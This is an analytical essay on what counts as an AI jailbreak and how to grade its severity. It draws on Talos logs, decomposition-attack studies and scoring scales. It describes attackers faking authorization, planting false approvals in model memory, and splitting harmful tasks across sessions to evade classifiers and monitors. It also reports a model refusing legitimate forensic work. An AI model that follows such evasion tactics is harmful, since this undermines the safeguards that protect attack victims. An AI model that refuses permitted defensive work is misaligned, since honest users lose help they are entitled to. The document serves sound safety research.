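Talos found only simple tricks. Attackers often claimed to own the system they were attacking, or called the work a competition or a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. One fraudster wrote into the model's permanent memory that all targets were approved in advance, so he wouldn't have to repeat the claim each session. Others split risky work across sessions and files, which Talos also found effective.

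Mascellino (2026) put task splitting in the headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*. The Talos study doesn't support ranking splitting above the attackers' lies, because Talos did not publish how many attackers used each method or how often each worked. The logs it collected also overrepresent people careless enough to leave them exposed.

Hephaestus is the closest case to a decomposition attack. No agent had the whole objective, and Talos attributes the toolkit's success to safeguards that check each request separately. Its operators compromised a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. But Talos does not identify the models behind the agents, and it notes that such toolkits can run on local models without safeguards. Using those models would not require jailbreaking.

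The intent view explains these logs better than the output view does. Attackers gave the model a false purpose by claiming to own a system, or withheld the purpose by splitting up the work. They used both methods for the same reason, and sometimes in the same operation, as the spies had in 2025. Under the output test, an investigator would have to decide whether each request was a jailbreak by checking whether the reply broke a rule, which would be an awkward way to divide the evidence when trying to understand what the attackers were doing.

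### Identical requests

Reworr points out that a criminal hacker and a penetration tester working for a system's owner carry out mostly the same subtasks. They differ mainly in what they do afterwards. If both send the same request, nothing in its wording distinguishes them, and the model has to give both the same answer.

Anthropic had to deal with this when it decided what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

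| Category | Examples | Reason for the category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Helps attackers much more than defenders | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Potentially very harmful, but also everyday work for professionals | Block for now |
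| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Tends to serve defense more than attack | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Anthropic accepts the intent view's premise that high-risk dual-use work can be legitimate or harmful depending on the context. But its classifiers can't check a user's authorization, so it blocks the whole category, even for honest testers, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

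Elsewhere in the scheme, whether a request is blocked depends on the type of work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, but blocks them anyway because they are so common in real attacks. Debugging falls in the benign category, so even a criminal can ask for help with it. A decomposition attack could exploit this by using only benign types of work, where the classifiers are not supposed to intervene whatever the user wants.

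Authorization is also different from intent. A contractor with a signed agreement may plan to sell what they find, and a well-meaning student may test a hospital's network without asking. Anthropic's usage policy permits security research with the owner's authorization and forbids looking for flaws without it, so it allows the contractor's work, at least until the sale, and forbids the student's. This is a sensible rule for a company to adopt, since it can ask to see a contract, but the rule depends on what the user has permission to do rather than what the user wants.

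A model can also treat every ambiguous request as if it came from a criminal. Reworr's tests give a rough idea of what this achieves. GPT-4 divided 46 harmful tasks into smaller questions, which Reworr put to three models from 2024.

| Model | Split questions answered | Harmful tasks fully achieved, according to an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 48% |
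| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 13% |

Reworr suggests that Claude did this because it tended to refuse requests that could serve either purpose, including one about anonymous messages. A single missing answer can leave a task incomplete, which would explain why a modest difference in answers led to a large difference in results. The exact numbers do not mean much, because Reworr marked the response rates as approximate and the models are old.

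This caution hurts honest users. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a "safety penalty" and gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While Hugging Face was dealing with a breach in July 2026, the main cloud model it used refused to analyze the forensic data. An investigator and an intruder might both want to know how a break-in worked, and in this case the refusal hurt the investigator.

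### Identity and patterns as evidence of intent

Supporters of the intent view can reply that a developer can check who the user is, so it doesn't have to infer intent from a single request. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which users can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Someone who has proved that they work for a security firm is less likely to be a criminal than someone who only claims to, so such proof is much better evidence of intent than the statements that worked on the models in the Talos logs.

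Verification shows who someone is and perhaps what they usually do, but not why they are asking this time. An employee can misuse approved access, and an intruder can steal the account. Strict checks also disadvantage students and independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them. Criminals who fail the check can use other models. One operator in Cisco Talos' study abandoned a model that kept objecting and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work.

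A user's pattern of requests can also be evidence of intent. Suppose 1% of the people who use the town's model are trying to identify the winner, and all of them ask the three questions. Everyone else has an independent 10% chance of asking each question. Each of the three questions a user asks then multiplies the odds that the user is trying to identify the winner by 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.

| Questions received from one account | Odds that the user is after the winner | Probability |
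|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Two | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| Three | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

The town could refuse the third question, leaving two possible winners, but it would wrongly refuse about one honest user for every ten attackers. If the attackers used a separate account for each question, every account would stay at 9%, and refusing at that level would affect about ten honest users for each attacker. Detection would also be harder than the example suggests. A reporter with a reason to ask one of these questions probably has a reason to ask another, so honest users would produce the suspicious pattern more often than the calculation assumes.

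Even a perfect pattern would show only that someone wants to know who won. It could not distinguish the losing bidder from the tester the town had hired, since both ask the same questions. To tell them apart, the town would have to check its list of authorized testers.

Sometimes evidence of the user's intent appears only after the model has helped. In another of the Talos cases, a user asked for a tool to test whether his home network could withstand a flood of traffic, and the model built it. It later emerged that he seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which he could use to attack other people's systems. The model then objected repeatedly, but he already had the basic tool.

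More evidence doesn't always reveal the user's intent, either. Talos had 64 sessions from the Portuguese-speaking operator who tested Brazilian websites. He kept test spreadsheets and had a report attributed to a security company, which suggests legitimate consulting. He also tried passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it did not belong to his target. Talos could not rule out either explanation, and says that in such cases it is hard to tell whether a client exists or the user invented one to get past the model's safeguards. If the operator's intent decided whether these sessions were a jailbreak, even investigators who had read all 64 could not say whether they were.

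## The view that the result of the whole task decides

After three questions, the user knows that bidder 6 won. On the result view, this counts as a jailbreak because the town guarded its model to keep the winner secret, and the user learned it by using the model. More generally, on this view, safeguards have failed if the guarded model brought a person materially closer to a serious harm, even if each reply looked harmless.

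AI companies reason similarly when they decide whether a model needs safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) summarizes the safety frameworks of the industry group's member companies. Under these frameworks, a developer adds safeguards once a model's abilities reach a set threshold and the model "could enable serious harm without them". If the safeguards exist to prevent that harm, it seems odd to say they held when someone has used the model to cause it. But the frameworks only govern when to add safeguards, so a company could follow one and still define a jailbreak much more narrowly.

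The word "materially" is necessary because almost any help brings someone slightly closer to their goal. The town's opening hours are useful to a losing bidder who wants to corner an official, but giving them out is not a failure. Writing the fraudster's courteous business letter is not a failure either, since he could have copied one from a book.

Other consequences of this view are harder to accept. If the reporter's three unrelated questions happen to identify bidder 6, the view implies that the safeguards have failed, although nobody attacked them. It also implies that someone who tricks a model into a forbidden reply hasn't defeated the safeguards if a textbook contains the same information. Anthropic's spokesperson argued roughly this when telling SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken Fable 5.

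Applying this view requires measuring how much the model's help advanced the attack. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it began developing with other companies after the June dispute, is meant to measure this for hacking.

### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

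| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain, or uplift | How far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
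| Ease of weaponization | How little work someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

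Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A technique might require a very good prompter yet produce something that even professional hackers would struggle to make. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because if only some of the results work and only an expert can pick them out, the attacker still needs the judgment that the model was supposed to replace.

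The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level: informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) describes the CJS-4 example as a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks, and the CJS-0 example as a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials.

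The scores are added together, so a high score on one axis can make up for a low one on another, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known, easy technique that worked on everything would score points on three axes without giving attackers anything new.

The provisional level is a minimum. The scorer may raise it but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

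- The model produced something severe enough to demand a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- No fix is available soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- The jailbreak can be linked with other unresolved findings, and the combined risk is materially worse.

The level is supposed to determine how fast the developer responds. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. In late November 2026, almost five months after publishing the scale, the company still called it "an early draft" and had apparently not revised it.

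### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw let attackers run almost any code they wanted on an affected system, and about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

Anthropic imagines three versions of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. Two take place in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool can find it, so the jailbreak adds a lot to what attackers can do and gets a high score. In the third, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three versions, and the third scores lower only because other tools have changed.

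The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual rating for software flaws, gives Log4Shell the maximum score of 10. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's rating, because CVSS rates the flaw, which is still dangerous to any company that hasn't installed the repair, while Anthropic rates what the model adds to an attacker's existing tools. The same distinction applies to the town's model. The day after the announcement, the model gives the same three answers to the same three questions, but the user learns nothing that isn't on the notice board.

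By Mitchell's account, a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires. A jailbreak that involves a publicly known flaw could therefore still score above zero if the model turned the flaw into a working attack much faster than existing tools could.

### Scoring the questions about the bids

Anthropic designed the scale for hacking, but it can also be applied to the sealed bids by treating the winner's name as the dangerous capability. The author, not Anthropic, assigned the scores in this table, assuming that the user has no other way to learn who won.

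| Axis | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain, counting one reply | Low | One answer still leaves four possible winners |
| Capability gain, counting the whole attack | High | The user learns exactly what the town wanted to hide |
| Breadth | Medium | The method works on other tenders, but only if the secret is one item on a short list |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium | It takes no skill at prompting, but the user has to ask several questions and combine the answers by hand |
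| Discoverability | High | Children use the same method in guessing games |

A disguised request that made the model name bidder 6 directly would score higher for ease of weaponization, because the attacker would have nothing left to assemble. The difference would be larger for a difficult technical task. Amazon's researchers, for example, needed several manual steps to turn Fable 5's output into working tests. But the deduction for manual work may not last. Glukhov and colleagues had one model write the questions and combine the answers, and once someone shares a program like that, the next attacker has much less to do.

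Manual assembly can also lower the score on two axes. Any expertise the attacker needs to tell good pieces from bad ones reduces the capability gain, and the labor of joining the pieces reduces the ease of weaponization. A scorer would have to be careful to count the expertise only under the first axis and the labor only under the second.

It's also unclear what "the technique" is. If it is the general idea of splitting a task, it is widely known and works on many tasks, but the attacker still has to devise the steps. If it is one finished list of questions, the attacker has almost nothing to devise, but the list works on only one target and may be secret. The scale suits a prompt that one person can hand to another better than a method that each attacker has to adapt.

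### One reply or the whole campaign

Whether to score each reply or the whole attack matters most when every reply is ordinary. Suppose an attacker gets a guarded model to do ten routine programming tasks, each of which many other models could also do. A scorer who looks at the replies one by one gives each a capability gain of zero and never scores the combined result.

Often that would be the right result for the whole attack too. If other tools could supply every piece just as well, the attacker could have assembled the same thing from them. But the guarded model may be slightly better at every step, and small advantages multiply. Say that it gets each step right 95% of the time and the best alternative manages 80%. If all ten steps have to work and failures are independent, the chances of completing the task are

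0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% with the guarded model

0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11% with the alternative

A scorer could easily dismiss the difference at any one step, but over the whole task it makes the attacker more than five times as likely to succeed. If the attacker can recognize a failed step and retry it once, the chances of success rise to about 98% with the better model and 66% with the weaker one, so the better model gives less of an advantage.

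Anthropic's draft doesn't settle which way to count. It defines capability gain by how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes the attacker, without explaining whether ten replies could amount to one jailbreak. Under breadth, it notes that a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps of a harm that requires several. The provision for linked findings comes closest to covering decomposition, but an ordinary answer to a permitted question wouldn't be a finding. It is also unclear whether a scorer may raise a level after the zero rule has stopped the scoring.

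Counting the techniques used in the 2025 espionage campaign gave a misleading picture of its risk. Anthropic compared the campaign with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and found that the spies had used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That was comparable to many attackers in the company's data who posed a medium risk, but Anthropic's method for scoring risk gave the campaign 100, the maximum. The campaign was unusual because it used AI to decide what to do next and carry it out without human intervention, which the catalog did not yet list. Anthropic devised the scoring method, so the 100 isn't independent evidence, but the example shows how a list of steps can omit what connects them.

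Researchers can also estimate a model's effect on a whole campaign before one happens. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) does this for several kinds of attack. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, used a model's scores on two hacking benchmarks to estimate how it would affect each factor in an attack. Simulations then combined these estimates and their uncertainty into an overall result. The results suggested that attacks would be faster, more effective and aimed at more targets. This is the right effect to measure, but expert guesses based on benchmark scores can't replace observations of attackers with and without the model.

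### Other ways of grading

CNAS proposed its own four axes on June 26, a few days before Anthropic's first outline.

| CNAS axis | From least to most serious | Closest axis in Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many in one field; many across several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | One exchange; a longer conversation; extended work by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | Minor or already available abilities; severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
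| Diffusion | One sophisticated team; groups sharing methods; a published prompt | Ease of weaponization and discoverability |

CNAS gives no formula for combining these into a single level, and no rule that ends the assessment when a jailbreak unlocks nothing new. A larger difference is that CNAS wants the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Security Agency to do the work. They would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models, and choose a response to match. The responses range from a patch to cutting off public access, and could include helping likely targets improve their defenses.

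Depth would help distinguish a jailbreak that gets one bad answer from one that can direct an agent for hours. It works poorly for a decomposition attack spread over separate conversations. Three questions from three accounts would each count as a single exchange, the least serious category, even though the whole attack is longer than any of them.

A third scale, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, comes from a bug bounty program for AI models and rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of companies affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, the range of subjects for 30%, and the output for 30%. The score doesn't account for what attackers could already do. If a jailbreak started working on more companies' models, its 0DIN score would go up, but its capability gain on Anthropic's scale might go down because attackers would have more alternatives. 0DIN's formula is useful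 for deciding which techniques the industry should fix, but a supporter of the result view can't use it to tell whether safeguards on one model made any difference.

### Expected harm

Even a full set of useful answers does no harm until someone acts on them. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, point out that most tests of jailbreaks ignore this step and treat every reply that isn't a refusal as equally dangerous. They propose this measure:

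expected harm = severity × the probability that the user carries out the harm, given the reply

In their model, the probability falls as "execution cost" rises. This cost covers the expertise, equipment and time required, as well as legal obstacles. A language model rated severity and cost on scales of up to 5, and people checked a sample of the cost ratings.

For the bids, suppose someone wants to pressure the winner, can approach only one bidder, and will succeed if that bidder is the winner. This harm has a severity of 4 in the table.

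| Answers received | Chance of approaching the winner | Expected harm | Increase over no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two | 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Three | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

The last column is an addition to the measure. Expected harm doesn't subtract what a person could have done without the model, so it is 0.5 even for someone with no answers. Subtracting that 0.5 gives a measure of uplift. As with leakage, the three answers add more together (3.5) than they would if scored separately (1.5).

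Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when a model split harmful requests into smaller ones. The average severity rating fell from 2.18 for the original requests to 0.62 for the pieces, and the average cost rating fell from 1.41 to 0.56. Yet in their attacks on a small open model, the combined replies were generally more useful to an attacker than replies to the original requests. Averaging the ratings of the pieces would therefore make the danger appear to have shrunk. The low cost ratings are misleading too, because the whole task can be hard even when each piece is easy to carry out.

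The study's other main finding is that models were better at refusing requests that would be hard to carry out than ones that would be easy, although the easy ones made up most of the harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations. If that holds for newer models, a developer that judges its safeguards by severity alone may overlook more likely harms. But the measure depends heavily on its severity scale, which treats a catastrophe as only five times as bad as a minor harm. This makes common, minor harms look more important than they would on a steeper scale like Anthropic's.

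### Whether it is a jailbreak and how bad it is

These scales grade how serious a jailbreak is, but they don't determine whether something is a jailbreak. In the third version of the Log4Shell example, the jailbreak gives zero uplift and is rated CJS-0, yet Anthropic still describes the model as jailbroken. In June, however, the company's spokesperson had used uplift as a reason to deny that Pliny had found a jailbreak at all.

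An attack can also be graded as severe without counting as a jailbreak. Someone who accepts the output test can deny that the three questions about the bids are a jailbreak and still call the leak severe. Glukhov and colleagues hold roughly this position, since they don't classify some attacks as jailbreaks but still want developers to measure the leakage from them.

Supporters of the result view can't separate the two questions so neatly, because they have to decide which point on a scale of severity counts as "materially closer". If every jailbreak has to reach CJS-3, most of what researchers report would not count as jailbreaking. If CJS-1 is enough, the word keeps more of its ordinary meaning, but people will argue over small differences between tools. Either way, a user who asks two of the three questions and then gives up has not jailbroken the town's model. A business that wants to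 suspend people for trying would need a separate rule about attempts.

I think it is better to use results for grading and to leave the word "jailbreak" to a simpler test.

Developers would still have to change what they grade. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting, so it might never score the severity of a report made up of ordinary questions, however much harm the answers made possible. The company could avoid this by scoring any credible route to serious harm and deciding afterwards whether to call it a jailbreak.

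### A baseline that moves

Under the result view, an attack that counts as a jailbreak today can stop counting as one because a different company has released a better model. This could happen quickly. According to AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded 73% of the time. Help that only Mythos could give at first will presumably stop counting as uplift once other public models reach the same level.

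A supporter can reply that a measure of uplift should do this, and that each score only needs to be dated. Verdicts based on whether a reply is forbidden also change, because developers revise what they forbid. According to Anthropic's documentation, Fable 5.1's safeguards block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that they allow vulnerability discovery in source code. A reply that counted as a breach in June could be permitted a few months later.

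The harder problem arises when several models improve together. Suppose three companies' models all hold the bids, and each would answer all three questions. Each company can truthfully say that its model gave the user nothing new, since the other two would have given the same answers. Every capability gain is then zero and every jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the user has learned the secret. If two of the companies then fix their models, the third model's score jumps without any change to that model.

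So the scale suits a company asking whether fixing its own model would make a difference. A government also has to ask whether the whole industry has made attacks easier, which requires a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before any of the models came out. CNAS's proposal to test each jailbreak on other companies' models would at least show when those models have the same problem.

### Who does the scoring

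Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors rating their own flaws. This problem especially affects capability gain, because the scorer chooses the tools for comparison. A generous list of "existing tools" can reduce the score to zero, and then none of the other axes counts.

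The draft provides some protection by making its criteria public, so outsiders can challenge a score, and by barring developers from using their discretion to lower one. But developers exercise that discretion after the scoring, so limiting it doesn't correct a baseline that was wrong from the start. Under CNAS's plan, government bodies would do the assessment, which removes the company's conflict of interest, though officials can have interests of their own, as the June dispute showed. Resilient Cyber would prefer an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks. OWASP has its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, at version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, the National Security Agency and NIST, so moving the scale there would reduce the company's influence but not remove it.

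Resilient Cyber also warns against treating any single score as a measure of risk. US federal agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide how urgently to repair software, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced them with a decision procedure that accounts for more context. The scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected system. Anthropic's axes also leave out the deployment. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and could be a disaster in an agent that controls a company's production systems. Deployers would have to adjust for this themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, judging by their record with CVSS.

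### The attacker's own skill

In a decomposition attack, the attacker plans the steps, notices bad answers and combines the rest. It can seem unfair to blame the safeguards for a result that depends so much on the attacker. The user who asks about the bids had to think of questions that halve the possibilities, and the model only answered yes or no.

Uplift is a difference, though, so it already accounts for skill:

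uplift = chance of success with the model − the same person's chance without it

Even the cleverest user could not have narrowed down the eight bidders without the model's answers, which might have been useless had the questions not been clever. The user and the model were both necessary, so there is no good way to divide the credit between them, but one can still compare what happens with and without the model.

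The comparison depends on who the person is. Suppose a model raises the chance of a successful attack from 70% to 90% for each of ten experts, and from 1% to 6% for each of a thousand beginners. It helps each expert four times as much as each beginner, but on average it leads to 2 more successful attacks by experts and 50 more by beginners. Anthropic reserves the top score for output at an expert's level or a large speed-up for experts. That makes sense if experts' attacks are far more destructive, but it could underrate a technique that gives modest help to many people.

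The UK's AISI sorts tasks by difficulty and records how often models solve them by themselves. CyberScoop took the results to mean that Mythos had narrowed the gap between amateur and mid-level hackers, but they don't measure how much people gain from using the model. A model that can do both beginners' and apprentices' tasks might well narrow the gap between its users, but finding out would require a test with human participants. Such a test is even more important for decomposition attacks, in which the model never receives the whole task and the person has to do the planning.

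## Whether harmless answers add up to harmful help

The three answers about the bids clearly add up to the secret, because the town's model has all the information and the user needs only simple logic to combine it. Real attacks are harder to judge, because some of the pieces may be in any library and the attacker may lack the skill to join them. The output test ignores harmless answers, so how much harm it misses depends on how often those answers give attackers substantial help.

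An experiment can help settle this question only if it shows whether the help came from the guarded model, a second model without safeguards, or the person who planned the attack. It also matters whether a search engine would have done as well.

### One model that refuses and one that doesn't

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, imagined an attacker with two models, a strong one that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that complies with nearly any request. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so the attacker can give the first to the strong model and the second to the weak one. For example, the town's model might write a persuasive business letter to bidder 6, and a weaker model could then add a threat.

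The researchers tried this on 300 requests for a computer program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model did only the ordinary programming. For comparison, each model also attempted the whole task alone, in one go and in steps. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw.

| Weak model | Best result alone | Together with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
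| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Jones and colleagues emphasize the jump from 3% to 43% for Llama 2 70B. But an attacker free to choose among the weak models would have picked Mistral or Mixtral, which succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, and adding Claude roughly doubled that rate. The result was similar in a test with 130 requests for hacking programs, where the better weak model's success rate rose from 11% to 22%.

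The strong model's skill mattered, since the weak models did much worse when they carried out the same steps alone. But the programs were at the level of an advanced programming class, so a competent programmer could have written them, and the researchers did not compare the strong model's help with a search engine's. They also split the programming task by hand. The models date from 2023 and early 2024.

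Jones and colleagues call the risk "fundamentally different from jailbreaking" and expect it to remain even if nobody can jailbreak the strong model. Their experiment supports this, because the strong model could help without producing anything harmful. The experiment doesn't show that splitting a task works better than jailbreaking, since the researchers tried only weak jailbreaks.

### Questions chosen to be hard

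Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that most safety tests can't show uplift because their questions are so easy that free models can already answer them. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak.

They also found that guarded models rarely refuse the questions in WMDP, the collection that Glukhov and colleagues drew on. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of them. An attacker has no reason to split a question that the model will answer directly, and splitting such questions lowered accuracy.

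The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, and kept a question only if it met these conditions:

- Several strong models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer.
- A safety-trained Claude model refused it.
- Two weaker open models usually got it wrong.

About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and a separate set of 15 in computer security. Answers counted as correct if the models agreed on them, without an expert's confirmation, so some may be wrong.

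In the decomposition attack, a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, split each question, sent the pieces to a guarded model, and used the replies to choose an answer. For the improved version, the researchers first trained the small model to split questions better. Each method had a limit of 12 queries to the guarded model per question. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly.

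| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 42% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 68% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 82% | 81% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 52% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 79% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 45% | 51% |

The original decomposition attack beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5. The improved version also beat it on o3 and, slightly, on GPT-4o, but roughly tied with it on the two Claude models and did worse on the other two models. Decomposition worked far better than jailbreaks on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks most, but it was not stronger in general. The GPT-5 result matters if developers keep getting better at blocking jailbreaks, although skilled people might have jailbroken GPT-5 more successfully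 than these automated methods did.

Measuring the gain from GPT-5's score of 1% when asked directly overstates it, because an attacker who gets a refusal can still use the weak model, Qwen. When Qwen both split the questions and answered the pieces, it scored between 28% and 33%, not much better than guessing. GPT-5's answers therefore added about 20 percentage points, and Gemini's about 50. This is good evidence that the help came from the guarded models, although it compares them with a weak model rather than a person using a search engine.

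However, not all the pieces were harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the split questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. An attacker who could write pieces that the models never refused might have learned more, but such pieces may not exist for some questions.

### Stronger open models

The gain also depends on how good the attacker's own model is. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger open models in place of the small Qwen.

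| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Llama and Kimi scored low alone partly because they refused some questions. An attacker who removed their safeguards would start from a higher score and gain less. GPT-5 added nothing to Qwen3's score, though this may be partly due to how the researchers chose the questions, since a Qwen3 model was among those that had to agree on the answers. Even so, the table suggests that much of the uplift in the main experiment came from pairing a guarded model with a very weak one. Open models have improved a great deal since then. In Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 dispute, for example, the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5.

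The uplift was smaller for the questions on computer security, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### Detecting the pieces

Brown and colleagues also measured how well a monitor could detect these attacks. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Llama Guard, an open classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. After training on examples of the attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

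Judging users worked better than judging single prompts. For each user, the researchers' system stores up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from their whole history, and a model reads them together. In the town's case, it would keep the three questions about the winner and drop those about opening hours. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when a large model read the stored prompts, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one.

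An attacker can still hide the pieces of an attack among harmless requests. When one prompt in 1,000 was harmful and the researchers set the system to catch 90% of attacks, only 14% of its alarms were correct, compared with 0.3% for a detector that read one prompt at a time. Storing the most suspicious prompts helps a lot, but a company that suspended everyone the system flagged would mostly suspend innocent people.

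The safe prompts in this test were pieces of ordinary WMDP questions on subjects similar to those of the harmful prompts, so they were probably harder to tell from the harmful ones than most real requests would be. But the system works only if the developer can trace all of an attacker's prompts to the same user.

### Agents that carry out the steps

When an agent carries out the steps, each action changes the same files and databases, so nobody has to combine the pieces afterwards. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tests this with DecompBench, whose 253 tasks involve harm inside a simulated company, such as tampering with records or stealing data. The researchers built the tasks from 101 handmade templates and designed each task to need several dependent steps. GPT-4o then split each task into subtasks, six on average. The agents received these one at a time and kept no memory of the conversation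 between them.

The filter models rated about 97% of the 1,522 subtasks harmless, and a person who checked a sample mostly agreed. If the ratings are independent, a set of six subtasks still has a 17% chance of including at least one rated harmful. Some subtasks look harmless only because their wording doesn't reveal what the agent will be handling. These are more like disguised requests than like the questions about the bids. Applying the output test to the agent's actions instead of its instructions might reveal a forbidden action.

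| Agent | Refused, whole task | Completed, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 0% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 0% | 15% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0% | 9% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 3% | 6% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 24% | 16% | 2% | 32% |

A task counted as completed only if every check passed. About three quarters of the checks were fixed rules, such as whether a particular record had changed, and GPT-4o judged the rest at least in part. The fall in refusals is too large and consistent to be explained by errors in judging. Refusals also fell for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the newest models in any of these experiments, though their developers have since released stronger ones.

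Those two completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Haiku. They refused a little more often, and the researchers also attribute the gap to overthinking. For every agent, most failures were mistakes in carrying out the steps rather than refusals, so more reliable agents might complete more of the tasks. But the researchers designed these tasks to be splittable, so the results don't show how many real harmful tasks can be split.

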